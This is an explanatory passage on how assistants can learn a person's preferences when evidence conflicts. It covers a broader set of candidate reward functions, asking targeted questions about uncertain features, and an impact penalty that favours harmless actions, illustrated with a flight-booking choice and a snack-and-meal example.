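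Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend falling back on a broader range of reward functions, including ones between those the two sources suggest. In their example, an assistant chooses among four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The $9 flight is best if an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar, the $6 flight if an hour matters twice as much, the $2 flight if they matter equally, and the $1 flight if a dollar matters nine times as much as an hour. The assistant should therefore treat all four flights as possible choices and check with Alice before booking.

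One method looks for reward functions that would produce behaviour in between what two sources of evidence about a person's preferences recommend. A broader range of reward functions is more likely to include the right one, but it leaves the machine less able to act. The method's developers tested it with theory and a toy environment, and found that it struck a good balance between caution and usefulness. If both sources agree on something undesirable, a method that relies on their agreement will keep the error.

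Asking works best when the question is specific. In a 2026 user study by Merker and colleagues, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the feature it was unsure of than when they received no guidance or only watched what the robot had learned. The method needs a short list of features, because even ten features give 1,024 possible sets that a person might have neglected. The researchers therefore use a language model to pick out the features relevant to the task. This saves the person's time, but the robot may never ask about a feature that the language model wrongly leaves out.

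Maya's case shows how a machine could act before it has an answer. Suppose it can throw the snacks away or have the meal ready when she gets home. The table gives the average gain per evening, counting present bias and noise as mistakes and ignoring the machine's effort.

| | Present bias, meal worth 1.4 | Guilt about ordering, meal worth 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Throw the snacks away | 0.26 | −0.10 |
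| Have the meal ready | 0.19 | 0 |

Having the meal ready removes the delay, so a present-biased Maya would choose the snack on only 17 percent of evenings. If she really prefers snacks, she can keep eating them, and would still choose them 65 percent of the time, so having the meal ready is also another test of which explanation is right. A machine that maximised expected reward would throw the snacks away once it was more than about 61 percent confident of present bias, whereas one limited to actions that do no harm under either explanation would have the meal ready.

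Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a compromise between these two rules, adapted from earlier work on machines that avoid side effects. It subtracts a penalty from the value of each action a in state s, equal to some weight λ times

Impact(s,a) = E_R[max(Q_R(s,∅) − Q_R(s,a), 0)]

where ∅ means doing nothing and the average is over the reward functions that the machine still considers possible. Only losses count, so having the meal ready has no impact. If the machine were 80 percent confident of present bias, throwing the snacks away would have an impact of about 0.02, and a λ above about 1.6 would make the machine prepare the meal instead.

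The penalty applies when the machine chooses each action, so it can start on an ambitious plan and stop to ask before a step that would rule out something the person might want. In 2021, existing algorithms for maximising reward while learning about it needed a lot of computation and worked only where preserving options was not a concern. The researchers therefore analysed learning about the reward and preserving options separately, although a machine helping Maya would have to do both at once.
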